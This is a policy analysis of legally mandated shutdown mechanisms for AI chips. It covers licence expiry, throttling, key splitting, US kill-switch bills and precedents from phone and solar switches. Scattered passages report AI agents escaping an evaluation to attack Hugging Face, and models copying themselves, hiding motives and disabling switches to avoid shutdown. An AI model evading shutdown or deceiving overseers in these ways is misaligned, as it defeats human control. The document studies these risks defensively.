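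The closest commercial product is Nvidia's Sentry, introduced in September 2026, but it has a different purpose. It monitors AI agents from a separate processor placed between the agent and the model it uses. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes it as part of a platform for keeping agents within limits their operators set. Nvidia says Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

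Sentry stops an agent rather than a chip, and Gulf News makes clear that, despite the headline, it is not a universal off switch. It works for an operator who wants the agent stopped, whereas a shutdown feature required by law has to work even when the operator objects. Sentry does suggest that manufacturers can sell supervision from separate hardware, although the claim about its speed is Nvidia's own.

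### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper from Princeton University, proposes an alternative to a full halt: circuits that restrict the chip's fast internal memory. The circuits can reduce the amount of memory available, delay its responses, limit how often it responds, or allow fewer parts of it to work at once.

The Princeton team chose memory because language models depend on it heavily. A model first processes the user's request and then produces its answer piece by piece. Cutting the main shared memory to an eighth of its normal capacity slowed the first stage by 80% but the second by only 3%. Making that memory eight times slower to respond slowed the second stage by 80% and the first by 3%. A regulator would therefore need at least two of the controls to substantially slow both stages.

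The team also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific ones. The memory controls slowed most of them far less than the AI work, though one scientific simulation was an exception under one of the controls. Switching off some of the chip's processing cores slowed nearly everything.

The controls also act quickly. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach its full effect, or about 57 microseconds at the stated speed of 1,410 million cycles a second. The paper gives this delay as about 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long. Either delay is negligible compared with the hours or days a licence takes to expire.

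These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. The team assumes that nobody can alter the hardware, so the paper does not test resistance to tampering. Slowing the chip also requires a separate trigger, either a signed command from outside or an on-chip detector of dangerous behaviour, which would depend on further research.

An 80% reduction is a weak shutdown feature because someone with five times as many chips could make up the loss, and an AI system that was copying itself would continue to do so. Ansari describes a stricter proposal from RAND, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. An H100 would then perform about as well as the Apple phone chip that scored 120 TPP. A hospital could still use it for light work, but a large AI model would be almost useless on it.

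Slowing is therefore best as a first stage. A law could require the chip to slow down shortly before its licence expires and then halt. Operators would then have time to save their work and contact the authoriser, and they could notice an accidental failure before it became dangerous.

### How close the designs are to working

Ansari's review is the broadest assessment of whether a law could rely on these designs. It draws on research from 2022 to 2026 on controlling AI through hardware, as well as engineering work in hardware security. Ansari grouped overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and graded each based on the nine-level scale engineers use for technology readiness.

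| Grade | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists | Physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible but has no working prototype | Built-in off-switches, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear way to build it | Joint control of training by several parties |

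Built-in off-switches, including Petrie's, are in the "requires R&D" (research and development) group. Remote disabling is rated as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, because of other states' objections. Licence checks receive a better rating if they only have to build on the security features of existing commercial chips, an approach Ansari calls near-term. A version that could withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chip still requires R&D.

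The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, not the result of an expert survey or laboratory tests. Ansari acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Even so, the review's central finding is hard to dispute, because a single public prototype would contradict it.

Ansari concludes that governments should not pass laws that treat immature mechanisms as if they already existed, because nobody could enforce them. It would be better to fund the research. This is a serious objection to requiring the feature immediately. If no manufacturer can make a compliant chip, the rule either bans all new accelerators or goes unenforced. People who want AI development to stop may accept a ban, but a legislature that wants safer chips would have to delay the rule until at least one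 design passes a test.

Ansari also argues that the feature does not have to be impossible to defeat, and that the standard should depend on who is trying to defeat it. For companies trying to avoid costs and for well-funded private groups, breaking the rules should cost more than obeying them. Governments have specialised laboratories, so the standard for them should be that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material but do not physically prevent them from doing so. Ansari thinks that even governments could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, and that interference with the design or manufacture of a whole production run is the greater danger.

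Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it and the owner fears the consequences. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who do not care. A state that has joined an agreement and admits inspectors probably belongs to the first group, but a smuggler with stolen chips will never let an inspector in. Ansari's standard is therefore right for declared data centres but too weak on its own for hidden chips, which are the ones licences are most valuable against.

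### Requirements a law can test

A statute could specify what the chip must do and let manufacturers choose how, since naming one design would tie them to something nobody has built. The times in this table are examples, and a regulator would have to set the real ones after trials.

| Requirement | Example of a rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | A connected chip stops within one minute of a valid command, and every chip stops within three days of its last licence | Time sample chips with and without a connection, both busy and idle |
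| Safe state | The chip warns its operator a day before expiry, gives no false results as it stops, and works again after renewal | Let licences expire during realistic hospital and power-grid work and check the results |
| Resistance to tampering | A specialist team with a fixed budget cannot restore unlicensed chips in large numbers, and its attempts leave traces | Hire an independent team, then ask separate inspectors to pick out the chips it handled |
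| Limits on data | The chip sends only what the authoriser needs to issue a licence | Record every message and compare it with a published format |
| Independent audit | A laboratory approves the design and examines random chips from each production run | Compare the chips with the approved design |

The time to halt has to be measured from the authoriser's decision until the last chip stops. If a manufacturer reported only the average time, three-day licences would appear to meet a two-day limit even though a third of the chips would still be running after two days.

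The safe state needs the most careful specification, because a chip that fails halfway through a calculation can be more dangerous than one that turns off. Its operator may act on the incorrect result. In Petrie's design, thousands of blocks each keep their own allowance, and he expects a fault in any one area of the chip to make the overall computation wrong. If some blocks ran out slightly before others, the chip might briefly produce incorrect results that looked valid. A law should therefore require the whole chip to stop and report the reason as soon as any block runs out.

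Exempting hospitals and power grids would leave powerful chips running, and an AI system or a thief could use them. Longer licences have a milder form of the same problem. A better rule would keep the chips covered and require the operator to have a backup that does not depend on them, such as a simpler program on an ordinary processor or a manual procedure. The regulator could test the backup by stopping the chips during a planned exercise. Petrie and colleagues' possible rules for FlexHEG also include a list of tasks that a chip would always be allowed to run. That could protect a scanner or a grid controller if the guarantee processor could recognise the task reliably.

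Power cuts are a particular problem for Petrie's design. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts, so a hospital that lost both electricity and its internet connection could not use its accelerators when the power came back. It could not store a spare licence in advance either, because each licence has to match a random number that the chip generates after restarting. Petrie describes an alternative block that uses a stored counter instead, so the authoriser could predict the next request and sign an emergency licence in advance. But nobody could cancel such a licence afterwards, so the law would have to keep these licences short and limit who may hold them.

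The law should set a numerical standard for tamper resistance, because a laboratory cannot confirm that a device is "tamper-proof." Petrie's target of more than 10,000 chips is a possible starting point for laws aimed at training. It is far too high for a law meant to stop an escaped model, which might run on a few chips. The test for such a law would have to measure the cost of restoring even one machine, and current designs would probably fail it if the attacker were a government. The laboratory should give the detailed results only to the regulator and the manufacturer.

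The law should bar the feature from collecting users' files and requests, the weights of any model, users' identities, and records of what they ran. A licence request needs none of this information. If the law also requires location checks, it should authorise them separately. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them could misuse both.

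Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes with each request, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks, but with 10,000 blocks it would send 160 kilobytes. Even a small message can worry an owner, who cannot tell by looking at a random number whether it is truly random or contains hidden information. This matters most in data centres kept offline to protect secrets. The alternative block with a stored counter has an advantage here too, because its request consists of a fixed block number and a count. The owner can therefore predict every digit and check that nothing else is being sent.

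An auditor has to examine both the design and the finished chips, because the factory could change a sound design. Petrie recommends taking apart a statistical sample of chips and photographing their circuits. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the entire design so that rival governments can examine it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a certification process like FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for testing cryptographic equipment. O'Gara and colleagues recommend adapting such standards to AI hardware and checking compliance through routine audits. The auditor should be independent of both the manufacturer and the authoriser, because the authoriser might have reasons to accept a feature that collects more data than the law allows.

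## Deciding who may order a shutdown

Using a shutdown feature requires someone to decide that a shutdown is necessary and someone to hold the secret keys needed to shut down the chips. Giving both jobs to one body makes a shutdown faster, but it also lets a single official, or a single person who steals the keys, stop every covered chip in the country. Klaassen and Frazier find current proposals for AI kill switches dangerously unclear about who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

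### Who could hold the power

The manufacturer would need the least preparation, because it knows its chips and already sends them signed updates. But it could also use the power against a customer in a payment dispute, and it may not be independent of the government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the company's board.

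The owner knows what each chip is doing and can often stop one dangerous job without interrupting the others. But the law is mainly for cases where nobody can rely on the owner to act.

A national agency can combine incident reports from many companies with secret intelligence and keep staff on duty at night. Several US proposals would give such an agency the power to order a shutdown. The main weakness of this option is that the agency's head usually answers to a politician.

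A court is more independent and has to give reasons, but it is slow. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a lawsuit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI over the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A lawsuit may be a reasonable way to decide whether development should continue, but it cannot stop an attack that will be over within hours.

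Several states could also hold the power jointly, which would reassure foreign buyers who do not want to depend on one government. However, each additional state could delay or refuse a shutdown, and the arrangement would need a treaty.

A national law can combine the other four. The owner would act first, and the agency would issue an order if the owner failed to. Independent key holders, perhaps including the manufacturer, would carry out the order, and a court would review it.

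### Keeping the keys

A law that requires both expiring licences and a shutdown command should require a separate key for each. A thief who stole only the licence key could then keep smuggled chips running, but would need the command key to shut down lawful ones.

Losing the secret licence key could be worse than having it stolen. Nobody can change the public key built into Petrie's chips, so if a fire destroyed the only copy of the secret key, no chip could get another licence and all of them would stop working permanently. The authoriser needs backups, but each full backup is another copy that thieves could steal.

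Splitting the key solves both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any three of five holders must agree to use it. The authoriser chooses a curve whose height is 7 where *x* is zero, such as:

y = 7 + 2x + x²

Each holder receives the height of the curve at one point. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can find the key, which is the curve's height at zero. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders cannot work out the key because many different curves pass through any two of the points. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two holders learn nothing about the key. In a related method called a threshold signature, three holders can sign together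 without assembling the key in one place.

The number of holders who must agree affects both reliability and security. Suppose that each of five holders has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of each one. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough |
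|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five holders to approve a shutdown is a good compromise here, but holders are never fully independent in practice. If all five use the same brand of safe or software, one flaw may expose them all. If one minister can dismiss three of them, the rule gives no protection against that minister.

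Chips that depend on licences keep running only while enough holders agree to sign. If *k* of *n* holders must sign each licence, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can cause a shutdown by refusing. If three of five must sign, three holders would have to refuse. If the law required all five to sign as a precaution, any one of them could stop every chip in the country.

Each holder would run a computer that automatically signs valid licence requests until the holder's officials tell it to stop. Petrie's chips might need hundreds of thousands of signatures a second, too many for people to approve by hand.

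Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage if a key is stolen. If a million chips are divided into batches of 10,000, there are 100 keys, and a thief who copies one can affect only 1% of the chips. This works only if the authoriser stores the keys separately. Batches are less useful for choosing which chips to stop, because chips from one batch may end up with hundreds of owners. To target particular owners, the authoriser needs the identity of each chip and a record of who has it.

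### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed US proposal that its sponsors have published in full. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, but OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only in the week of the introduction, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. This timing weakens the complaint that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the attack.

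The bill covers a company that operates an AI system and offers it to others, if developing the system used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary of homeland security would update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

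- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

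These triggers apply too late and too broadly. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have happened already. The loss-of-control trigger has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would apply to an AI agent that booked the wrong flight because it was pursuing a goal nobody had given it. The secretary would have the power to act in that case, though the response would probably be mild because it would have to be proportionate.

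The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents escaped during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue, however, that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it may not cover unreleased models. DW notes that a kill switch would not have stopped a product still in testing.

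A company could face a fine of up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the rules on emergency orders. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so each day of the higher fine would take about two weeks of that revenue. A company with $73 billion in annual revenue earns $200 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop its main product. Against a company that size, the power to refer the case to the attorney general may be more useful, because the attorney general could ask a federal court to intervene even before a violation occurs.

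A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The order remains in force while the secretary reconsiders it. The bill sets no deadline for the court, doesn't limit how long an order may last, and doesn't provide compensation for a mistaken order.

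Under one clause, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This would be especially dangerous in a law on chips, because a company whose off switch failed in an emergency could escape a fine by repairing it afterwards. Regular tests would have to find defects in a built-in shutdown feature before an emergency.

The bill mentions hardware only in its definition of an AI system, which includes hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously. That might describe a robot. The bill also lists reducing a system's share of computing power among the measures the secretary should consider. Companies that run AI would have to carry out these measures, but chipmakers would not have to build anything into their chips.

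### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and wanted a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

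The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This works better in an emergency than a rule that requires past harm, but officials would be more likely to make mistakes because they would have to predict the harm.

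California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18. It gave state agencies until November 16 to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, but did not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* (2026) adds that the order also raised the possibility of an independent organisation continually verifying that the switch works.

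The agencies' report recommends giving state officials the power to order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

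Developers would still have to act first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state could step in when companies refuse to contain a system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. It adds that the recommendations acknowledge how hard it is to stop models already running on independent servers. A shutdown feature in the chips would be most useful there, but California has not proposed one.

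| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | In a House committee | Only through companies that run AI |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked in the Senate | Kennedy describes a duty on models, not chips |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | Introduced in July | The suspension power applies to a company's AI development |
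| California's recommendations | State officials | Need legislation | Through developers and cloud providers |

Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues think that voters have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that states may still move faster than Congress.

### The suspension of June 2026

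Without relying on a kill switch law, the US government used its export-control powers in June 2026 to order a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone, including users in the United States. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a reaction citing the directive as further evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed.

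The episode shows that an order can stop far more than its target, and the same could happen with chips. If the authoriser can only stop a whole data centre, an order against one customer will also stop every other customer there. A law that requires the least disruptive measure must therefore ensure that the hardware can carry out a narrow order.

The case shows that governments could still order shutdowns without a shutdown law, by using general powers written for other purposes. Those powers may have weaker safeguards. Because Anthropic obeyed, the case is not evidence of what would happen if a company refused.

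### Objections to giving anyone the power

The most serious objection is political abuse. A president could use an AI emergency as a pretext to shut down the computers of a newspaper or a political opponent. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises a separate federal executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability. A narrow trigger, independent key holders and automatic court review would make abuse harder, but they would probably not stop a government that already controlled the courts and the key holders. Foreign owners have even less protection, because they cannot vote that government out.

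Security specialists worry that a shutdown system would give attackers a single target. Split keys and separate batches make theft harder, but an attacker who only wants to cause damage can try to knock the licence servers offline. Having several servers in different places and licences that last longer than a repair would take protects against this, but longer licences make a shutdown slower.

A switch may also create a false sense of safety. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch to avoid being turned off. Unlike a switch in software, one in the chip does not need the model's cooperation. But a capable AI system could attack the authoriser's computers or deceive the people who run them. The signing computers should therefore be kept as separate from other networks as possible, and no AI system should operate them.

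Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown systems are already standard in refineries and chemical plants. A refinery can measure a dangerous pressure or temperature, but no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI system that is getting out of control. Officials would therefore have to act on incomplete evidence, and some of their orders would be false alarms.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

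A simple rule is to stop the chips if

p × A > C

where *p* is the probability that the harm will occur without a shutdown, *A* is the amount of harm the shutdown would avert if the threat is real, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The cost includes any deaths or injuries that the shutdown causes, as well as lost revenue.

Suppose an agency suspects that an AI system is preparing an attack from a group of data centres. The agency estimates a 2% chance of an attack, which it expects would cause $50 billion in damage. It can shut down only the data centre where the activity began, which would avert half the damage, or the whole group, which would avert 60%. Copies of the system elsewhere would cause the remaining 40%.

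| Order | Harm averted if the threat is real | Expected benefit at 2% | Cost of stopping | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | $25 billion | $500 million | $30 million | $470 million |
| Whole group | $30 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |

Both orders pass the test, but stopping one data centre is better. The wider order would prevent another $5 billion in damage and cost another $270 million, so it is better only if the probability is above 5.4%. An agency that compared the wider order only with doing nothing would have approved it and stopped far too much.

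At a probability of 2%, 49 out of 50 such orders will prove unnecessary, so an agency that follows the rule perfectly will look foolish most of the time. The law should require that officials be judged by the evidence they had, not by whether the attack came. It should also provide for the cost of many false alarms.

The rule fails to limit shutdown orders when the possible harm is human extinction. If officials valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, the total would be $80 quadrillion. A one-in-250-million chance of averting that loss would justify the $300 million order. Nobody can estimate such a small probability, so an official could use the rule to defend almost any shutdown.

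A law should require specific evidence about the system to be shut down, however large the possible harm. People who fear extinction may object that strong evidence will come too late. The law could partly meet this objection by allowing a short, narrow shutdown on reasonable suspicion and requiring stronger evidence to extend or widen it.

### Draft safeguards

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with possible rules for a law on chips. The time limits are starting points for a drafter.

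| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | Possible rule for a chip law |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | A listed incident has occurred | The agency gives written evidence that specified chips are running, or are about to run, a system that threatens mass deaths or comparable damage |
| Least disruptive measure | Action must be proportionate | The agency explains why action by the owner, slowing the chips or stopping fewer of them would not be enough |
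| Time limit | None | The order ends after seven days unless a court extends it |
| Court review | The company may file within 60 days | A judge on call reviews every order within 24 hours, even if nobody complains |
| Compensation | None | Owners who did not cause the incident recover proven losses, up to a limit |
| Public record | The secretary reports to Congress, with no deadline | The agency publishes the order and its reasons within a week, leaving out details that would help an attacker |

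The time limit on a shutdown order has to account for how long licences last. If licences last three days and an order also ends after three days, the last chips will receive new licences just before they would stop, and the average chip will be off for only a day and a half. With a seven-day order, even the last chip stays off for four days. When the order ends, licences should resume automatically, so that the agency cannot prolong a shutdown by doing nothing.

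Compensation should come from a central fund, perhaps financed by a small fee on each chip. If the agency had to pay from its own budget, it might hesitate to issue a justified order. Owners should be paid even when the threat was real, as long as they had no part in it, because the shutdown protected everyone else at their expense.

The judge should be able to see secret evidence and to narrow an order as well as cancel it. A judge who could only approve or reject an overly broad order would have to choose between stopping too many chips and stopping none. The key holders should receive the judge's decision directly, so that they do not depend on the agency to tell them its order is no longer valid.

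## Writing the requirement into national product law

California's 2014 smartphone law and South Australia's 2020 rules for solar installations both require shutdown features in ordinary goods. A chip law could copy many of their clauses, but it would meet more resistance because chip owners have less reason to cooperate than phone owners.

### California's smartphone law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) covers smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015, and sold in the state after that date. Each phone must come with software or hardware that can lock it when it is out of its owner's hands. A locked phone cannot make ordinary calls, send texts or browse the internet, but it can still call 911 and receive emergency alerts. The lock must survive a factory reset, and the owner must be able to undo the lock.

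The phone must offer to turn on the lock during setup, but the owner may decline or turn it off later. The legislature wanted the lock in every phone because thieves cannot tell which phones have it enabled. Officials who want to use the lock to interrupt someone's service must follow section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code, according to the California Legislature's *2017 California Code* (2017).

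Phone thefts fell, but much of the fall came too early for California's law to be the direct cause, since no phone had to comply until the middle of 2015. iPhone thefts in San Francisco fell by 38% after Apple introduced its own lock in September 2013, in contrast to thefts of Samsung devices, according to The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014). Smartphone thefts across the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*.

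*Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (ABC7 News, 2017) reports that officials credited the law with a drop in the city's smartphone robberies, which fell by 22% from 2015 to 2016 and by 50% since 2013. These percentages imply that for every 100 robberies in 2013 there were 64 in 2015 and 50 in 2016, so about 70% of the fall had happened by 2015.

The contrast between Apple and Samsung is the best evidence that locks deter thieves, because both brands' phones were on the same streets with the same police. It is weak evidence that the law worked, because Apple introduced its lock before the law required one. Apple may have done so because it expected a law, but the figures cannot show that. The San Francisco comparison also came from two prosecutors who were campaigning for a kill switch, and Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research*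 dismisses the research behind the bill as shoddy. Comparing California with other states would not settle whether the law reduced theft, because manufacturers sell much the same phones everywhere.

### South Australia's solar switch

On mild, sunny days, rooftop panels can supply so much of South Australia's electricity that demand on the large power stations becomes too low to keep the grid stable. Since September 28, 2020, anyone installing or upgrading a solar system in the state has had to appoint a "relevant agent", a registered party that can disconnect the system remotely in an emergency. The owner chooses the agent, but only someone with legal authority can direct the agent, according to the South Australian Government's *Remote disconnect and reconnection of electricity generating plants*.

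The first use came on March 14, 2021. *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) is the incident report by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Demand on the grid fell below the 400-megawatt safety threshold at 1:43 p.m., but AEMO's procedure relied on forecasts, which did not predict a lasting fall until 2:30. One minute later, AEMO instructed the transmission company, which passed the instruction to SA Power Networks, the local distributor. Demand was back above the threshold 12 minutes after the first instruction, and all the solar systems were running again by 4:45.

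SA Power Networks turned off about 71 megawatts of solar power. The new switch worked, but only 14 megawatts were turned off through the new agents, and the state still needed older, cruder methods for the rest. SA Power Networks turned off 17 megawatts by controlling large systems directly, and the other 40 by raising the voltage on parts of the network until some panels tripped off.

RenewEconomy's *Regulatory over-reach* objects that about 12,500 households lost their solar power without compensation and had to buy electricity from the grid. That number probably includes homes disconnected by the higher voltage, because 14 megawatts would be only 1.1 kilowatts per home. The complaint about compensation is fair either way, and chip owners would have far more to lose.

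### The covered device and the ban

California's definition of a smartphone lists features that anyone can check, such as the ability to run apps and connect to a fast mobile network, and excludes specific products, including tablets and laptops. A chip law can similarly define covered devices by a performance threshold: "A covered device is any chip with a total processing performance of [number] or more, and any computer or component that contains one." The regulator would publish a list of models above the threshold so that customs officers do not have to calculate performance themselves.

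The ban needs to be wider than California's, which penalises only retail sales. A cloud company might import accelerators for its own use, rent them out, or design chips for its own data centres, all without selling any. The clause should forbid anyone from making, importing, selling, leasing or putting into service a covered device without a working shutdown feature. Banning manufacture also stops domestic factories from making chips without the feature for export.

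### Who sets the technical standard

A court can strike down even a careful standard if the legislature never gave the regulator the power to set it. In November 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required devices that could receive digital television broadcasts to obey a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal marking a programme as not to be redistributed. The rule covered every such device sold after July 1, 2005. Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*.

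The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down on May 6, 2005, eight weeks before it was due to start. The commission had cited no specific law that let it control receivers after a broadcast was complete, according to the opinion in *American Library Association v. FCC* published by FindLaw. The court concluded that Congress had never given the commission this authority, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Manufacturers had already begun making compliant devices, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee said at a later hearing on whether Congress should grant that authority.

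A shutdown feature also controls a device after its sale, so a rule requiring one would almost certainly face the same challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security already classifies AI chips for export control. If it used its export-control powers to require a shutdown feature in chips sold domestically, a court could easily reach the same conclusion as in 2005. The statute should name the agency and state that it may regulate how covered devices work throughout their lives.

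The legislature should set the main requirements, such as the maximum time a device may take to halt and the limits on data collection, and let the agency set the numbers that will change. California let each company choose its own kind of lock. Chipmakers could likewise choose their own circuits, but they would all need to use a common format for licences and commands. Otherwise, the authoriser would have to run a different system for every brand.

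The Clipper chip shows why outsiders should try to break a design before it is adopted. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to access them. The government promised that the design was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and political support collapsed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The centre opposes such mandates and cites Clipper as an argument against all of them. The case better supports a narrower conclusion, that a chip law should require a public trial, with rewards for anyone who defeats the feature, before the standard becomes binding.

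The 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act would require location verification first and have the Commerce Department study whether to add other mechanisms, including a kill switch. The centre concludes that manufacturers would in effect have to install one, but the clause it cites only orders officials to examine whether this is feasible.

### Testing and certification

Every requirement in a chip standard needs its own test, because manufacturers build what the regulator tests. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) reports that makers of inverters, which convert power from solar panels for use on the grid, appeared to design their products to pass the official tests. Compliance could be poor with requirements that were in the standard but not in the tests. A clause that only requires the feature to be "secure" will probably have no effect on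 the product.

A device that can meet a standard may still be installed with the wrong settings. All 12 inverters that laboratories had tested under Australia's 2020 standard appeared capable of the required behaviour during grid faults if configured properly. But data from manufacturers suggested that only about 37% of inverters installed in early 2022 had the correct settings, with rates ranging from 10% to almost 100% depending on the manufacturer. This was partly because installers had to choose from complicated menus that still listed the old standard. Ten manufacturers agreed to remove it, which AEMO estimated could raise the overall rate to about 78%. The equivalent for chips would be to ship them with only the lawful setting.

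Some Australian electricity networks now test each new solar installation. The NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026) describes a short on-site check that the system can communicate reliably and is ready to respond to remote signals. A data-centre operator could run a similar test on each new machine by letting its licence expire and then renewing it before taking on paid work.

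Testing machines one at a time is not enough either. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) found that 30–50% of installations complied soon after a new scheme began, rising to 70–80% after two or three years. When operators sent a signal to large numbers of systems at once, only 70–85% of the correctly installed ones responded. Multiplying that by the later compliance rate suggests that about 50–68% of all the systems that should have stopped did so. Some systems took up to six hours to respond because the manufacturers' servers passed on the signal late.

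Data centres have professional staff and better connections than houses do, so chips would probably respond more reliably than home solar systems. But a solar system that misses a shutdown command may keep running, while a chip that misses its licence renewal stops. If the same share of chips had communication faults, a licence system would turn off 15–30% of lawful machines. The regulator should run a large drill before the law takes full effect, since these faults would affect hospitals and banks as well as AI companies.

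A chip law in Europe could build on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers have to assess their products against security requirements, keep technical records and apply the CE mark, and importers have to check that they have done so. Some riskier types of product need an outside assessor. Lawmakers could add the shutdown feature to these requirements and make outside testing compulsory for all covered devices. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 also puts duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, but it is a weaker starting point because it applies only to consumer products and relies on the manufacturer's own statement of compliance.

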